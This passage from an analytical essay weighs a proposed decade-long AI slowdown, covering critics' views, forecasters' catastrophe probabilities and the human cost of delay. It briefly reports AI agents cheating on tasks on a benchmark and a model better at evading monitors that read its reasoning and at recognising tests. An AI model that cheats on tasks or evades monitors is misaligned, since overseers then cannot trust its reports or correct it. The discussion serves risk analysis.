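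Some critics think even a well-run decade would fail. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gives a 98% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control if the leading companies keep advancing much as they do now. Another suggests that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. This commenter wants to use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide whether to build superintelligence at all. One of Plan A's authors replied that most people are very unlikely to get such an improvement even within 60 years. He thinks better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and stricter standards of proof could also prepare the world, and warns that more intelligent people might simply build superintelligence faster.

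These critics think more research on today's kind of AI has little value, and may be harmful if it makes people overconfident. Evidence from a secure cluster could change their minds only if methods developed on weaker models kept working on much stronger ones. If every attempt to make expert-level systems honest failed, that would support their view and give governments a much better reason to stop at that level.

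People who expect ordinary testing and gradual deployment to be enough can point to real improvement. A benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks instead of doing them. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. If developers can find a fault, reduce it and release each model cautiously, they may be able to handle stronger systems the same way, in which case a decade's delay would gain little.

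However, a cheating rate of 0.8% would still mean 80 cheats a day if 10,000 agents each had one opportunity to cheat per day. Test results may also become less informative as models improve. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Gradual deployment works best for faults that appear early and do limited harm, so the disagreement is largely about whether the worst faults will be of that kind.

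### The published probabilities

Members of the AI Futures Project have put numbers on several of these outcomes:

| Estimate | Who made it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% chance of adoption | Plan A's authors | Governments adopt Plan A or something like it |
| About 15% chance of total catastrophe | Kokotajlo | Governments adopt Plan A |
| 95% chance of a great future | One of Plan A's authors | Plan A lasts ten years and governments carry it out well |
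| 50% chance of a great future | The same author | A ten-year slowdown uses harsh compute limits with no exemption for safety research |
| 20% chance of a great future | The same author | No slowdown |

One author estimates that a simple ten-year slowdown would raise the chance of a great future by 30 percentage points, and that using the decade as Plan A recommends would add another 45. He therefore expects what people do during the slowdown to help more than the delay itself. The extra 45 points aren't all due to alignment research, since Plan A also includes public research, safety rules and preparations for a collapse. He also thinks a slowdown that came too early could leave the world worse off. Safety research done before the transformer, for example, might have been mostly useless afterwards.

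These figures are judgements. The project's members wrote a detailed scenario and modelled parts of it, such as the speed of AI progress, but they had no earlier superintelligences to compare it with. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The estimates also come from colleagues who share many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

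The 95% is conditional on success at most of the difficult steps. It applies to the scenario's path, in which, as Astral Codex Ten explains, America makes only good choices. Kokotajlo's 15% is harder to interpret, because the same project gives the agreement roughly a 50% chance of collapsing or weakening seriously within ten years. If half of all agreements broke down and the rest carried no risk, an overall risk of 15% would mean that only 30% of breakdowns ended in catastrophe. Yet Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current racing conditions. He may expect a later race to be safer because people will have learned more, or he may be assuming that the agreement mostly holds. But compute overhang could make a later race more dangerous.

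The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the "least bad plan" it knows of, but the low chance of adoption reduces its expected benefit. If adoption raised the chance of a great future from 20% to 95%, a 5–20% chance of adoption would raise today's chance by only about 4 to 15 percentage points. Kokotajlo expects that, all things considered, people won't solve these problems in time.

### The cost of delay

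By Carlsmith's figures, about 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so roughly 7.5%, or about 600 million people, would die during a ten-year delay. A safe superintelligence in 2030 might have saved many of them, but not all, because new treatments take time to test and distribute and some deaths have causes that treatments don't address. The 600 million figure is therefore an upper limit on the lives lost to delay.

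Suppose, though, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and that only people alive at the start count. If Plan A carries a 15% risk of killing everyone and 7.5% of people die while they wait, about 79% can expect to survive. Racing ahead gives them a better chance only if its risk is below about 21%. Kokotajlo puts that risk above 50%, so for him the delay is clearly worthwhile. Someone who puts it at 10% would need the decade of research to cut the risk to below 3% for delay to be worthwhile, which is a demanding standard, especially for a person who already expects ordinary testing to work. Counting future generations would favour delay much more strongly, because extinction would prevent them from living.

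Carlsmith's own threshold, which accounts for a small yearly risk of some other disaster, is a reduction in the risk of catastrophe of 0.1 to 1 percentage point for each year of delay. Plan A claims an improvement of 75 points over ten years, or 7.5 a year. If most of this comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, the estimate could be seven times too high and still meet the stricter threshold of 1 point a year. But the first years might bring large gains and the tenth almost none if researchers had run out of good ideas. Plan A allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved, so governments would have to keep checking whether another year would still reduce the risk.

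People would also keep much of the benefit of AI. Under Plan A, expert-level systems would work on medicine, the economy could roughly double every year, and most people would be much richer than they are today. They would still miss some years of the faster growth and better medicine that a safe superintelligence in 2030 would bring, and the cap on robots could hold back laboratory work in particular.

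A halt would have greater drawbacks. Patients would have to wait longer for any treatment that depended on stronger general AI, and alignment researchers would have only today's systems to help them. People could still use existing models and specialised systems, and Kokotajlo thinks that even today's AI would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. But if a halt collapsed after several years without much progress on safety, the people who died waiting would have lost their chance of a cure, and everyone else would face nearly the same risk as before.
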